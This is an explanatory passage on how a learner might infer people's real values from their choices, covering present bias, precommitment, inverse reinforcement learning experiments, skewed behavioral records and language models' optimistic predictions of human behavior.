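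Laibson also gives an example in which a person chooses how much effort to make. An effort of e reduces utility by e²/2 immediately and raises it by e later. The best effort is 1 when planning in advance but β when the time comes, so with β = 0.5, people do half as much as they planned. A learner that saw both the planned and the actual effort could calculate β by dividing the actual effort by the planned effort. From the actual effort alone, it couldn't tell whether the person had done half of what they planned or all of it.

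O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999), in *Doing It Now or Later*, offer a more familiar case. Asked in February, almost everyone would rather do seven hours of an unpleasant task on April 1 than eight hours on April 15. On April 1, most of us would put it off. By the formula, anyone with a β below 7/8 will do so, so even a mild bias is enough. The strength of the bias seems to depend on what people are choosing. Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2013), in *Working Over Time*, found very little inconsistency when people chose between sums of money at different dates, and considerably more when they chose when to do tedious work. If a learner estimated β from someone's finances, that value might therefore be badly wrong for their drinking.

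Suppose the drinker's bottle is worth 6 in the evening and, for a person who wants to stop, does harm worth 8 the next day. Under this formula, the bottle is worth −1 to them in advance but +2 at nine in the evening. In the softmax model with α = 2, they will drink on about 98% of evenings. A contented drinker, for whom the bottle does no later harm, will drink practically every evening. An evening of drinking therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 0.98, and a whole week changes the odds by only about 12%, whereas the standard model got a ratio of 1.2 million from the same week. Nightly drinking is now almost worthless as evidence, so the learner has to rely on what the drinker does at other times, such as giving away the key in the afternoon.

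This follows from the assumption that β is 0.5, not from anything the learner observed about the drinker. The formula also contains nothing about judgment, so it doesn't establish that the person's view the day before is their real one. O'Donoghue and Rabin make another normative assumption when they say they consider it natural to evaluate people's behavior from a "long-run perspective", meaning by what fully informed people would wish in advance.

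### Naive and sophisticated people

The behavior of present-biased people also depends on whether they foresee their bias. Naive people expect their preferences to stay the same, while sophisticated people know exactly how their preferences will change. O'Donoghue and Rabin treat these as two extremes and think that most people are partly naive and partly sophisticated.

In the exercise example, a naive person intends every evening to exercise the next day, and every morning decides against it. A sophisticated person foresees this and would sign a contract that imposes an immediate fine of 3 for skipping. On the day, they would exercise and avoid the fine, because exercising would be a loss of 2 and skipping a loss of 3. The naive person has no reason to sign, since they expect to exercise anyway. Only sophisticated people want to shrink their own menu, the set of options from which they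 will later choose.

The absence of a commitment is therefore weak evidence that someone is content. They may be naive about the problem, or they may know about it but have no good way to bind themselves. Ericson and Laibson also point out that people can have present-focused preferences without reversing their plans or wanting to restrict themselves.

Foresight can even make behavior look worse. O'Donoghue and Rabin show that when the reward comes first and the cost later, sophisticated people give in sooner than naive people with the same preferences. Someone saving a good bottle for an anniversary may realize that they will open it the week before anyway. Waiting only until that week seems less worthwhile, so they open it tonight. A naive person expects to hold out until the anniversary, and that mistaken belief helps them wait. An observer might conclude that the person who opened the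 bottle early cared less about the anniversary.

### The walker, the donut store and the vegetarian cafe

Evans and colleagues built both kinds of people into an IRL model. They used hyperbolic discounting, a smoother version of the formula above. A reward d steps away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, where k sets how steeply the value falls. If k = 1 and each step is one day, a person takes $100 today over $110 tomorrow but prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30.

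In their main example, a person walks through a small grid of streets to lunch. One donut store is close to the starting point. A second, identical store is on the shortest route to a vegetarian cafe, but a longer route to the cafe avoids it. Each meal gives one reward on arrival and another a step later, so a donut can be delicious at first and regrettable soon afterwards.

In an invented example, a donut is worth 10 on arrival and −10 one step later, while lunch at the cafe is worth nothing on arrival and 12 one step later. With k = 1, the walker values the options as follows.

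| Option | Steps from the start | Value at the start | Value at the second store's door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearer donut store | 2 | 0.8 | – |
| Second donut store | 3 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Cafe by the short route | 5 | 1.7 | 3 |
| Cafe by the long route | 8 | 1.2 | – |

Alice is naive. At the start, the best option is the cafe by the short route, so she sets off that way, but she goes into the second store when she reaches it. Beth has the same preferences but is sophisticated. She knows the short route would end in a donut, worth only 0.5 to her at the start, so she takes the long route to the cafe. Without the long route, a walker like Beth would go straight to the nearer donut store, unless she correctly foresaw that the cafe was valuable enough for her to walk past the temptation.

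Evans and colleagues gave the learner a prior over many possible walkers, who differed in what they liked, what they believed about the restaurants, how steeply they discounted, how noisily they chose, and whether they were naive, sophisticated or didn't discount at all. From Alice's walk, the learner inferred that she was either naive or choosing very noisily, because someone who simply wanted a donut would have gone to the nearer store. If she was naive, she must value the cafe more than the donut, since she set out for it, but not by enough to resist the donut. Her walk can therefore be evidence that she prefers the cafe, even though it ended at a donut store.

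Evans and colleagues then showed the learner three walks by one person, two to a donut shop and one to the cafe by the long route. A standard learner with no model of time inconsistency infers that this person prefers donuts, since they chose them more often, and treats the long walk to the cafe as noise. The new learner assigned a probability of 0.59 to the person preferring the cafe, and this rose when Evans and colleagues lowered the prior probability of very noisy choices.

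They also asked people about the same walks. In the first experiment, 120 participants rated possible explanations for a walk like Alice's or Beth's. They rated giving in to temptation highest for Alice's walk and avoiding temptation highest for Beth's. But the participants knew that the walker had accurate information, and had already seen the same walker go to the cafe twice. In a second experiment with 71 people, Evans and colleagues left out that background and let participants write their own explanations. False beliefs and plain preferences were more common explanations than temptation. One participant suggested that the walker didn't know about the closer donut store. The learner gave its three highest scores to the same explanations as the participants did.

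In the third experiment, which used the set of three walks, 54% of the 50 participants thought the person preferred the cafe, with a margin of error of 7 points. Evans and colleagues call this a majority, but an even split falls within that margin. The result still counts against the idea that people simply equate what someone chooses most with what they value most. It doesn't establish that the cafe is the right answer, and Evans and colleagues want a better standard than human guesses. If Armstrong and Mindermann are right that people share assumptions about how wants lead to actions, a close match with human judgment mainly shows that the learner has the same assumptions.

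Beth's detour is the part of the example that matters most for commitments. It adds three steps to her trip, and its only benefit is that it avoids the donut store. A person whose preferences stayed the same along the way would have no reason to take it. The detour is therefore a self-imposed restraint, although Beth makes no promise and signs nothing, and it appears in the same record of movements as her other choices. The learner gives the detour extra weight without a special rule for restraints, because hardly anyone would take that route unless they wanted the cafe and distrusted themselves.

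How much weight Beth's route carries as evidence depends on which other explanations the learner considers. In one version of the task, a noodle shop was closed, and we would also expect Beth's route from someone who set out for noodles without knowing this. It would help to know what the walker knew. It would also help to observe a second walk after the donut store had closed for good, because a sophisticated person would then take the short route, while someone who enjoys a long walk would not.

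### A learner with two systems

Alice and Beth each have a single set of tastes and a discount curve that leads them to reverse their plans. Peysakhovich (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2*, instead gives each person two reward functions, based on a distinction psychologists often make between a fast, automatic system 1 and a slow, deliberate system 2. Peysakhovich imagines a dieter choosing between a donut and a kale smoothie. For system 1 the donut is worth 1 and the kale 0, while for system 2 the donut is worth −1 and the kale 1. System 2 makes the choice, but overriding system 1 takes effort in proportion to the reward system 1 misses, and ψ measures how hard this is. Kale today is then worth 1 − ψ and a donut −1, so the dieter chooses kale only if ψ is no more than 2.

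When the dieter orders a snack for tomorrow, both systems discount it, system 1 more heavily. With a discount factor of 0.6 for system 1 and 0.99 for system 2, the dieter will choose kale as long as ψ is no more than 2 × 0.99/0.6 = 3.3. A person with a ψ of 3 therefore eats a donut today and, given the chance, commits to kale for tomorrow. Peysakhovich mentions people who pay a personal trainer to get them out of bed at six in the morning, a service they would not need if they could get up on their own.

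In a simulated grid with a donut and a smoothie on it, a person of this kind walks around the donut, as Beth did, instead of taking the shortest path to the smoothie. How far around they go depends on the effort of each step. In what Peysakhovich calls the sophisticated version, this effort reflects what the person will actually do, and they pass one square away from the donut. In the naive version, the effort is what it would be if they were going to end up eating the donut, and they stay much farther away from it. "Naive" here describes system 1, so it has almost the opposite effect from Alice's naivety, which took her right to the door.

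Peysakhovich then tested whether a learner could recover the two reward functions. Each learner was given the true discount rates and 50 simulated walks from every possible starting square. Standard IRL inferred that both kinds of people liked donuts. Walkers who started close to the donut ate it, and with only one reward function the learner could explain this only by giving donuts a positive reward. A designer who trusted the result would offer a donut to someone who, by system 2's standard, would be better off with nothing. Two-system learners with the right version of the model correctly inferred that only system 1 liked donuts. Of the learners with the wrong version, the one that assumed the sophisticated version still ranked the snacks correctly for naive walkers, but the one that assumed the naive version made mistakes about sophisticated walkers.

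These results come from simulated walkers designed to fit the two-system theory, so they are not evidence that people work this way. They do show that such a learner needs to see choices made both near the temptation and far from it. The walkers revealed their conflict by eating the donut when they started next to it and avoiding it when they started far away. If every walk had begun beside the donut, the learner would have seen little except walkers eating donuts. A grocery assistant that sees only what the drinker does at nine in the evening is in roughly the same position, and it would learn more from an order placed on Sunday morning for the week ahead.

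Peysakhovich considers it an advantage that the model can be used to determine clearly whether an intervention helps someone. This depends on Peysakhovich's stated assumption that system 2's reward is the person's true reward.

### When the learner knows the bias and still can't find the reward

The earlier theorem by Skalse and Abate concerned a learner that was slightly wrong about how people discount. A learner can also fail when its model of discounting is exactly right, which follows from *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025).

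Skalse and Abate begin with the example of a gym. Before discounting, joining is worth −1, exercising one step later is worth −16, and the benefit a step after that is worth 30. With hyperbolic discounting and k = 1, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = +1 at the start. Once the person has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, and going home is worth 0. A naive person joins and then goes home. A sophisticated person foresees this and never joins. Skalse and Abate also consider a resolute person, who sticks to the original plan and exercises. In this example, joining the gym is not a sign of self-knowledge, because membership doesn't stop anyone from going home. A learner that counted every gym membership as a precommitment would misread the naive person.

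To correct for present bias, a helpful system would need to know what an agent should do under a different way of discounting. Skalse and Abate find that the behavior of each of the three types generally doesn't reveal enough about the reward function to work this out, even with unlimited data. The exercise example, with β = 0.5, shows why.

| | Cost on the day | Benefit the next day | Value on the day | Value without present bias |
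|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exercise does the person good | 6 | 8 | −2 | +2 |
| Exercise does nothing for them | 2 | 0 | −2 | −2 |

On the day, exercise is worth −2 to both people, so they will skip it equally often whatever their α. Even a learner that knows β exactly can't tell them apart from their behavior that day. Yet a system that corrected for present bias should get the first person to exercise but not the second.

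The proof generalizes this example. It starts with any reward function, adds some reward at one moment, and subtracts a larger amount one step later, chosen so that the two changes cancel under the person's own discounting. In the table, the second person's exercise is better by 4 on the day and worse by 8 the day after, but the 8 counts for only half. The person behaves as before, but the changes no longer cancel under any other discount rate for that step. The reward "potentials" in the previous section were harmless as long as the learner kept using the same discounting, whereas here the aim is to use different discounting.

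Skalse and Abate prove this for almost any task that has to end within a fixed number of steps. The person's actions need only affect the probability of at least one situation other than the end. A learner can still predict what people will do in the same task, and the proof doesn't show how plausible the alternative reward functions are. A designer who knows from medical research that exercise is good for people could rule out the second row of the table by assuming that the person cares about their health, but couldn't rule it out from anything the person did.

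A choice made in advance would be a more direct test. If the two people have to decide the day before and can't change their minds, exercise is worth 0.5 × (−6 + 8) = +1 to the first and 0.5 × (−2 + 0) = −1 to the second, so the first will usually choose to exercise and the second usually won't. A learner that knows α and β can combine the advance choices with the choices on the day and solve for both the cost and the benefit. If it doesn't know β, it needs further evidence, such as Laibson's comparison of planned and actual effort. Skalse and Abate mention earlier work on reducing ambiguity by combining several environments, but that work assumed exponential discounting.

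This test works for naive people too, as long as both options are binding. Offering them a way to commit themselves would reveal much less, since they don't expect to need one. The learner also has to assume that exercise has the same drawbacks and benefits whether or not the person committed to it. Without this assumption the theorem applies again, because a reward function can give one value to exercise that people freely choose that morning and another to exercise they can't get out of. The assumption can fail, since some people resent even rules they made themselves.

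## How skewed data and cynical readings distort inferred values

A blunter possible explanation than akrasia or present bias is that the drinker likes drinking every night and talks about stopping because it sounds better. That is surely true of some drinkers, but a learner that assumes it of everyone will make cynical inferences, which means concluding from skewed data or a wrong model of choice that people are more selfish, impulsive or insincere than they are.

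A learner can infer the wrong values if it has an accurate record of what people did but explains it wrongly, or if its record contains too large a share of bad conduct. Even with a complete record, it may overlook that people had no good option. A harsh conclusion doesn't count as cynical inference if it is true.

### Do people mean what they say about self-control?

In a 2007 post for Econlib, the economist Bryan Caplan argued that much, perhaps most, of what people say about their self-control problems reflects social desirability bias, the tendency to say what others approve of. He imagines a man who loses his wife and children because he drinks. If the man calls himself a fool, he gets some pity, but if he admits that he likes whiskey better than his family, people are horrified. He can keep drinking either way, so he has a reason to claim an inner conflict whether or not he feels one.

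Caplan also named a test: stickK, a website that some academics at Yale were about to launch, where people sign a contract to forfeit money if they miss a goal such as losing weight. He predicted that it would stay a niche business because most alcoholics and obese people don't want to change if that means being sober or hungry. By the time of his second post for Econlib (2014), stickK's users had about $17 million at stake, and the company took credit for 2.5 million cigarettes not smoked, equal to a pack a day for about 340 smokers over one year. Caplan thought this impressive for a start-up but an "abject failure" by national standards, and concluded that the average person with a bad habit doesn't care very much about it.

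The figures are weaker evidence than Caplan suggests. Naive people see no need for a contract, however sincerely they want to change, and for many others the contract is a bad deal. Michael Sullivan, a reader who replied to the first post, pointed out that a contract only adds a penalty. Suppose staking $500 would raise a smoker's chance of quitting from 20% to 40%. The smoker would still have a 60% chance of losing the money, so they would lose $300 on average in return for a 20-point increase in their chance of quitting. That makes sense only if quitting is worth more than $1,500 to them. A smoker who would gladly pay $1,000 to quit should refuse, and Caplan's test would count them as someone who doesn't care. Another reader mentioned Weight Watchers, a large international company whose members have to step on a scale at meetings at least once a month. Demand for restraint may therefore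 be much larger than demand for stickK.

The blogger Scott Alexander raised a more basic objection in *Would Your Real Preferences Please Stand Up?*, where he calls Caplan's view the Cynic's Theory and the ordinary view the Naive Theory. The Naive Theory is that the man wants to stop drinking, but his unconscious mind takes control of his actions. The Cynic's Theory is that he wants to drink, but his conscious mind makes him believe otherwise. In both theories, the conscious mind determines what he says and the unconscious mind determines what he does, and the only difference is which part's preference counts as real.

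Whichever part of the mind decides whether a man drinks presumably also decides whether he signs a contract. If so, the Naive Theory predicts few customers for stickK too, and its sales can't settle the matter, as Alexander points out in a footnote. Alexander sides with the conscious mind because it can reason and has moral views, whereas Caplan trusts what people do. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, each has made a normative assumption.

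I think Alexander is right about people who believe their own excuses, but not about people who are lying. A liar has no reason to keep pretending when alone. Alexander reports that he has tried techniques against procrastination without telling anyone, and that some of them worked. He also observes that dieters don't usually eat cupcakes as soon as they are alone, and feel guilty if they do.

Private commitments are good evidence against deliberate pretense. Suppose 30% of people who want to stop drinking announce it to their friends, and so do 30% of people who only want to look good. The announcement then has a likelihood ratio of 1. Suppose also that 10% of the first group secretly lock the liquor cabinet and give up the key, but only 1% of the second group do, perhaps because they have a teenager in the house. Locking the cabinet has a likelihood ratio of 10, although it is much rarer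 than the announcement.

It is hard for a learner to collect such evidence. People who know that an assistant is watching are no longer acting in private, and people who describe their private efforts afterwards may be trying to impress, as Alexander admits he could be. A private commitment also can't rule out self-deception. Someone who has come to believe their own excuse may lock the cabinet sincerely, which leaves open the question of which part of the mind to call real.

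### Lost wallets

Caplan's theory is about what people secretly want, which is harder to check than how they behave when they could profit from dishonesty, and whether others can predict that behavior. Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues (2019), in *Civic honesty around the globe*, had research assistants hand in 17,303 "lost" wallets in 355 cities across 40 countries. At the front desks of places such as banks, hotels, museums and police stations, the assistants told an employee that they had found the wallet on the street, then hurried off. Each wallet was a transparent card case with a key, a grocery list and business cards giving the owner's email address. Some also held the local equivalent of $13.45.

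The employees contacted the owner of 51% of the wallets with money and 40% of those without. If people cared mainly about themselves, they should have returned fewer wallets when there was money to keep. In the United States, the United Kingdom and Poland, Cohn and colleagues also tested wallets containing $94.15. Contact rates in those countries were 46% with no money, 61% with the smaller sum and 72% with the larger one.

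Cohn and colleagues looked for less flattering explanations of why people reported fuller wallets more often. Security cameras and bystanders didn't explain the pattern. When they collected some of the wallets, over 98% of the money was still there, and they found no sign in surveys that people expect a bigger reward for returning more. When they left out the key, which is useful only to the owner, reporting fell by about 9 percentage points, so some of the honesty seems to come from concern for the owner. They think the rest of the pattern arises because keeping a fuller wallet feels more like theft, but the evidence for that is weaker because it comes from asking people how they would feel.

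They also asked 299 people to predict the rates for the United States, with a bonus for accuracy. The average predictions were 73% for empty wallets, 65% for the smaller sum and 55% for the larger one. These people expected more honesty about empty wallets than the experiment found, so they weren't cynical across the board, but they misjudged the effect of temptation. 64% expected reporting to fall as the sum grew, and only 18% expected it to rise. A group of 279 academic economists did somewhat better, but on average they also failed to foresee the increase.

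A learner with the same theory of motives would underestimate people's honesty in the very cases where they had the most to gain from dishonesty. The experiment is a limited measure of human honesty, though, because the people who received the wallets were employees at a public counter, and they might act differently if they found one alone on a dark street. Average rates also varied by country, from 14% to 76%.

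### When the log keeps the wrong acts

A learner can have a sensible theory of motives and still reach a cynical conclusion because of how somebody collected its data. Suppose that 60 of every 100 acts are kind and 40 are selfish, but a log keeps only 10% of the kind acts and 40% of the selfish ones, perhaps because selfish acts lead to complaints. The log will then contain 6 kind acts and 16 selfish ones, so only

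6 / (6 + 16) ≈ 27%

of logged acts look kind. Every entry is accurate. Adding a million more acts won't help, because the log will still show 27%, and the learner will only become more confident.

A learner given the two rates can correct the skew by counting each kind entry 10 times and each selfish entry 2.5 times, which recovers the 60 and the 40. Without the rates, it can't tell from the log how often people are kind. The log would have the same proportions if people were kind 90% of the time and a selfish act were 24 times as likely to be recorded as a kind one. Records of commitments can be skewed too. For example, a casino's list of people who asked to be turned away will make gambling problems look universal.

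Social media feeds are a real example of selective records. In April 2023, Twitter ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a tweet or lingering on it for two minutes. Milli and colleagues compared the tweets selected this way with the latest tweets from accounts users followed. The selected tweets expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations overall and 0.75 among political tweets. They also expressed more hostility toward the other political side, by 0.24 standard deviations. Anyone who learned about people from that feed would think they were angrier than their latest tweets suggest. Users also felt worse about the other side after reading the selected tweets, though this may not have lasted.

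The platform can then make a second mistake by treating engagement with angry tweets as proof that users want them. When asked, users rated the engagement-based selection slightly higher overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated its political tweets lower, by 0.18 standard deviations. Engagement was therefore a tolerable guide to what users said they wanted, except for political tweets.

### Clicks made without thinking

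*The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) describes the general fault as predicting one thing while hoping for another. For example, a recommendation algorithm predicts clicks, and its designers hope its predictions will reveal users' preferences.

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) mathematically models a platform that tries to make its users happy but sees only how much they engage. Because the users don't always choose what they want, they can spend a long time on the platform and get very little out of it. A series of changes can also raise engagement steadily until users suddenly quit. Whether more engagement is good for users depends on how the content changes. For example, a video site might keep people watching for an extra 20 minutes by offering better documentaries or by starting the next clip automatically,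 and its log would show the same increase in both cases.

If thoughtless clicks are part of the problem, an algorithm should learn worse things about people from choices they made in a hurry. Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023), in *Automating Automaticity*, tested this in the case of prejudice. They asked 981 people to choose four movies from a list of recommendations by strangers, and randomly gave the strangers names that suggested a race and gender. Some participants had 15 minutes and were told this was plenty. Others had five minutes, with a clock counting down in milliseconds. Those with 15 minutes were 1.4 percentage points more likely to choose a movie if the recommender's name suggested someone of their own group. For the hurried participants, the gap was 3.1 points.

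Agan and colleagues then trained one recommendation algorithm on the hurried choices and another on the slower ones. The first ranked recommendations from a participant's own group 2.7 places higher than others, and the second about one place higher. In a repeat with 753 white men, neither the hurried nor the slower choices showed statistically significant favoritism, yet both algorithms still favored the men's own group, by 3.3 and 1.9 places. Part of the reason is that an algorithm averages over many similar choices, which reduces noise and makes a faint tendency easier to detect. However, the repeat fits poorly with the theory about haste, because the measured favoritism in the choices was slightly smaller among the hurried men.

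Agan and colleagues also studied Facebook. In the United States, 662 users shared their screens and rated how much they wanted to see each post. Facebook's News Feed ranked posts by friends of the user's own race 1.19 places higher than posts by other friends that the user wanted to see just as much. A study of 200 users in India found a similar gap between Hindus and Muslims. "People You May Know", which suggests new friends, showed no detectable bias in either country. Users say they think harder about whom to befriend than about what to scroll past, so this result fits the theory, but the two systems differ in other ways, and the researchers couldn't see how either one works.

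Users might have hidden their prejudice when they rated the posts. Agan and colleagues think this unlikely, partly because none of the 50 participants they asked guessed that the study was about race.

However, slower answers aren't always more generous. In the timelines that Milli and colleagues rebuilt from users' ratings, hostility toward the user's own political side fell but hostility toward the other side didn't, and fewer tweets came from the other side. So people may favor their political allies on reflection as well as on impulse. But Milli and colleagues had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, and users might have welcomed politer opponents if those tweets had included any.

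### Decent people in a bad game

Even a complete record of people's actions can make decent people look selfish if it leaves out the situation they were in. For example, two people who fish the same lake can each hold back or overfish, and each person's payoff depends on what the other does.

| | The other holds back | The other overfishes |
|---|---|---|
| Decent person holds back | 4 | 0 |
| Decent person overfishes | 3 | 2 |
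| Selfish person holds back | 4 | 0 |
| Selfish person overfishes | 5 | 2 |

The decent person prefers sharing the lake, worth 4, to exploiting a neighbor who holds back, worth 3. But if p is the probability that the neighbor holds back, holding back is worth 4p and overfishing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. So even a decent person will overfish unless p is above 2/3, while a selfish person will overfish whatever p is.

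Overfishing is strong evidence of selfishness on a lake where people trust each other (p = 0.9), but where p = 0.5 it is no evidence either way (a likelihood ratio of 1), because selfish and unselfish people both overfish. A learner that sees only the catches can't tell the two lakes apart. Some social media use may be a trap of this kind, in which people join only because everyone else has.

For two selfish people, the lake is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other chooses, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. In the human data used by *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), players cooperated considerably more when they kept the same partner than when partners changed. An observer who saw only the games with changing partners would have thought people less cooperative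 than one who saw all the games.

The dictator game seems to avoid this difficulty, because one person decides how much of a sum to give a stranger, who has no say. Capraro, Di Paolo and Pizziol (2023), in *Assessing Large Language Models' ability to predict how humans balance self-interest*, collected 108 such experiments from 12 countries. In the standard version, people gave away 30.6% on average. When they could also take some of the stranger's money, they took money on average. In another version, people had to give everything or nothing, and the experimenters changed only the verb in the instructions. Only 5% made the generous choice when it was described as "boosting" the other person, but 29% did when the alternative was to "steal". Generosity, at least as these games measure it, depends heavily on the options people are given and how those options are worded.

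The written record also leaves out the constraints people acted under. A 2025 forum post by Beyond Singularity, *The 'Bad Parent' Problem*, warns that AI will learn from the deceit and ruthless competition that society rewards instead of from the ideals it professes. That could happen, but if the rewards explain the conduct, the conduct is weaker evidence of what people value. Sornette, Lera and Wu (2026), in *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural*, point out that language models learn from treaties, debt deals and trade talks in which one side had little choice. They place blackmail at the far end of a range that also includes take-it-or-leave-it contracts under monopoly. A learner that looks for values in commitments can't tell from a signature alone whether it was given freely or under pressure.

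### Language models and the opposite error

When researchers test language models, they mostly find them too optimistic about people, even though the training text includes so much about wars, frauds and lawsuits. Capraro and colleagues gave GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, the instructions for dictator games and asked how 1,000 people would behave. Across the standard games, it predicted that people would give away 42.4% of the money, about 12 percentage points more than they did. In the games with detailed results, it predicted that 21.6% of people would give away everything, when only 8.5% did, and that 22.3% would keep everything, when 34.7% did. In *A publicly available benchmark for assessing large language models* (2025), they found that the later GPT-4o was also too optimistic. They suspect the training text, or the later stage in which human raters reward good answers, but couldn't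 establish the cause.

Much newer models have a similar tendency. Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, used a story about a doctor who learns that a colleague is billing an insurer for treatments that never took place. When the doctor reported this, four of Anthropic's Claude models, including Fable 5.1, rated concern for others as a motive 0.59 to 1.59 points higher than human participants did on a six-point scale. The models also rated self-interest and the wish to harm the colleague lower than the participants did.

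Perhaps such a model detects malice but has learned not to mention it. To test this, Wu and Shi examined a smaller model, Gemma 4 12B, whose internal activity they could read. They trained probes, which are simple detectors, to recognize each motive in that activity. The probes found little sign of self-interest or malice, in line with the model's ratings, so it didn't seem to be hiding either motive. But its ratings for duty and concern for others were well above what the probes found. In a related story, human participants mentioned a wish to hurt or embarrass colleagues in 8.5% to 16.3% of their answers, and Gemma did so in at most 1%. When Wu and Shi gave the character a grudge, Gemma's share rose to between 55% and 93%, which shows that it can describe malice when the story supplies a reason for it.

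The models aren't necessarily wrong about the doctor, who is fictional and has no real motives to check. The human answers are only a comparison, and people may be too suspicious themselves, as most were about wallets full of money. The dictator games are better evidence of error because predictions about them can be compared with what people did.

A learner also cannot safely use language models as stand-ins for people. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) reviews many kinds of strategic games and finds that models generally play more fairly, more cooperatively or closer to the game-theoretic solution than people do. In studies of the prisoner's dilemma, people cooperate in about 20% to 50% of choices. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) found that every model it tested either cooperated far more often than that or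 never cooperated.

Models can also overestimate how rational people are. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) asked several models to predict people's choices in almost 10,000 problems involving gambles. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with always taking the gamble that pays more on average, while people's real choices correlated at only 0.48. According to The Daily Star's *AI overestimates human rationality, study finds*, researchers found that models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash made a similar error in a number-guessing game.

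When Liu and colleagues gave models someone's choices and asked what the person liked, the models again assumed that the person had acted rationally. Most people make the same assumption when they judge others, and GPT-4o's answers correlated with human ones at 0.97. This assumption can lead to cynical conclusions. A learner that thinks a drinker is rational will expect them to keep a resolution to stop, and if they break it, the learner will conclude that they never wanted to stop.

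A learner trained on professed ideals would overestimate how kind people are. If we swap the rates in the earlier example, the log keeps 40% of kind acts and 10% of selfish ones. It then contains 24 kind acts and 4 selfish ones, so people look kind 86% of the time instead of 60%. Eulogies and company mission statements probably favor good conduct in this way, and a constitution can promise rights that the state ignores. Voluntary commitments could mislead the learner too, since people may adopt them partly to look good.

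The cynical reading is sometimes right. About a third of the people in the dictator games kept everything, when nobody could punish them for it and the stranger had done nothing to deserve it. Some drinkers also like drinking. Suppose one of them lives alone, has never tried to cut down except when a worried sister visits, and orders seven bottles for the week on Sunday morning, while sober and with nobody to impress. Haste, temptation and social pressure can't easily explain that order, so the assistant should put the wine on the list.

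## Why choosing to restrict oneself carries information

If someone orders seven bottles of wine on a calm Sunday morning, that is good evidence that they want wine. Suppose they instead ask the shop to refuse any wine orders from them until the following Sunday. This request is stranger, because they could get the same result by not ordering. The most likely explanation is that they expect to want wine during the week and would rather not get it.

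### Ulysses at the mast

Economists and philosophers call this precommitment, which means acting now to remove a future option or make it less attractive. Their standard example comes from the *Odyssey*. Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew tie him to the mast and orders them to tighten the ropes if he begs for release.

*Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (Strotz, 1956), which introduced precommitment into economic theory, opens with Ulysses's order to his crew to tie him to the mast. Strotz showed that people who don't discount the future at a constant rate will generally abandon their plans. Those who notice this can precommit, either by putting the later choice out of reach or by arranging a penalty for it. Otherwise they must settle for the best plan they can expect to follow. Strotz gave the example of Christmas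 Clubs, which made people save for Christmas through the year at low interest. He also took his own salary over twelve months instead of nine, although he could have used the interest he gave up.

Schelling (1982), in *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, distinguished precommitment from ordinary planning. A traveler who correctly predicts wanting to watch the late movie usually asks for a hotel room with a television. Another traveler correctly predicts the same desire but doesn't want to give in to it, and so asks for a room without one. Schelling said he would even pay extra to have the set disconnected.

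The philosopher Jon Elster made Ulysses the emblem of self-binding in his 1979 book, *Ulysses and the Sirens*. In the chapter *Ulysses Revisited* (2000), he wrote that people bind themselves against passion, changes of preference and inconsistency over time. They do this by removing options, attaching penalties or delays to them, or keeping themselves from knowing that they exist. Julius Caesar did something close to the last of these. According to Seneca, he burned letters that other Romans had written to his defeated rival Pompey because he preferred not to risk becoming angry with the writers.

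### Why a smaller menu is hard to explain

In the usual theory of choice, a menu is worth as much as the best thing on it. If a restaurant that serves salad adds cake, a customer who prefers salad can ignore the cake, so the addition does no harm. For the same reason, taking the cake away does no good, and it may do harm if customers aren't sure what they will feel like eating. A customer with stable preferences therefore has no reason to pay for a smaller menu.

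This is why giving away the cellar key could be stronger evidence than a night's drinking, and why Beth's detour around the donut store was informative. But the argument assumes that removing options has no other effects, which is often false.

### Salad and cake

Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, turned this idea into a formula for the value of a menu A:

U(A) = max_{x∈A} [u(x) + v(x)] − max_{y∈A} v(y)

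u measures how good each option is to a person who can commit to it in advance, and v measures how tempting it is at the moment of choice. The person picks the option with the highest u + v, a compromise between the two. If the menu has only one option, v cancels out and the menu is worth that option's u. If it has several, resisting the most tempting one takes effort equal to the difference in v between that option and the one the person picks.

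Suppose salad has u = 5 and v = 0, and cake has u = 2 and v = 4. Salad alone is worth 5 and cake alone is worth 2. When both are available at lunch, salad scores 5 and cake scores 6, so the person eats the cake. The menu with both is worth 6 − 4 = 2, the same as cake alone. In the morning, this person would therefore give up as much as 3 units of utility to have the cake removed from the lunch menu.

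If the cake is less tempting, with v = 2, its score falls to 4 and the person eats the salad. The menu is then worth 5 − 2 = 3, which is 2 less than salad alone. The difference is the effort of resisting the cake, which someone watching the meal would not see.

The table compares these two people with two others who feel no temptation, one who likes cake best (u = 6) and one who likes salad best.

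| Person | Salad alone | Cake alone | Both | Eats, given both | Would give up to remove the cake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly tempted | 5 | 2 | 2 | Cake | 3 |
| Mildly tempted | 5 | 2 | 3 | Salad | 2 |
| Likes cake best | 5 | 6 | 6 | Cake | 0 |
| Likes salad best | 5 | 2 | 5 | Salad | 0 |

A learner that observed only what people ate would confuse the strongly tempted person with the cake lover, and the mildly tempted person with the salad lover. It could tell the two people in each pair apart by what they would give up to change the menu.

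The size of the payment is harder to interpret. Both tempted people think salad is better than cake by 3, but the mildly tempted person pays only 2 because they expect to eat the salad anyway and are paying only to avoid the effort of resisting the cake. In general, the most a tempted person will pay is the difference in u or the difference in v, whichever is smaller. A payment of 2 therefore shows that the person values salad over cake by at least 2, provided they have predicted their own behavior correctly. The learner also has to see what the person eats to know which difference the payment measures.

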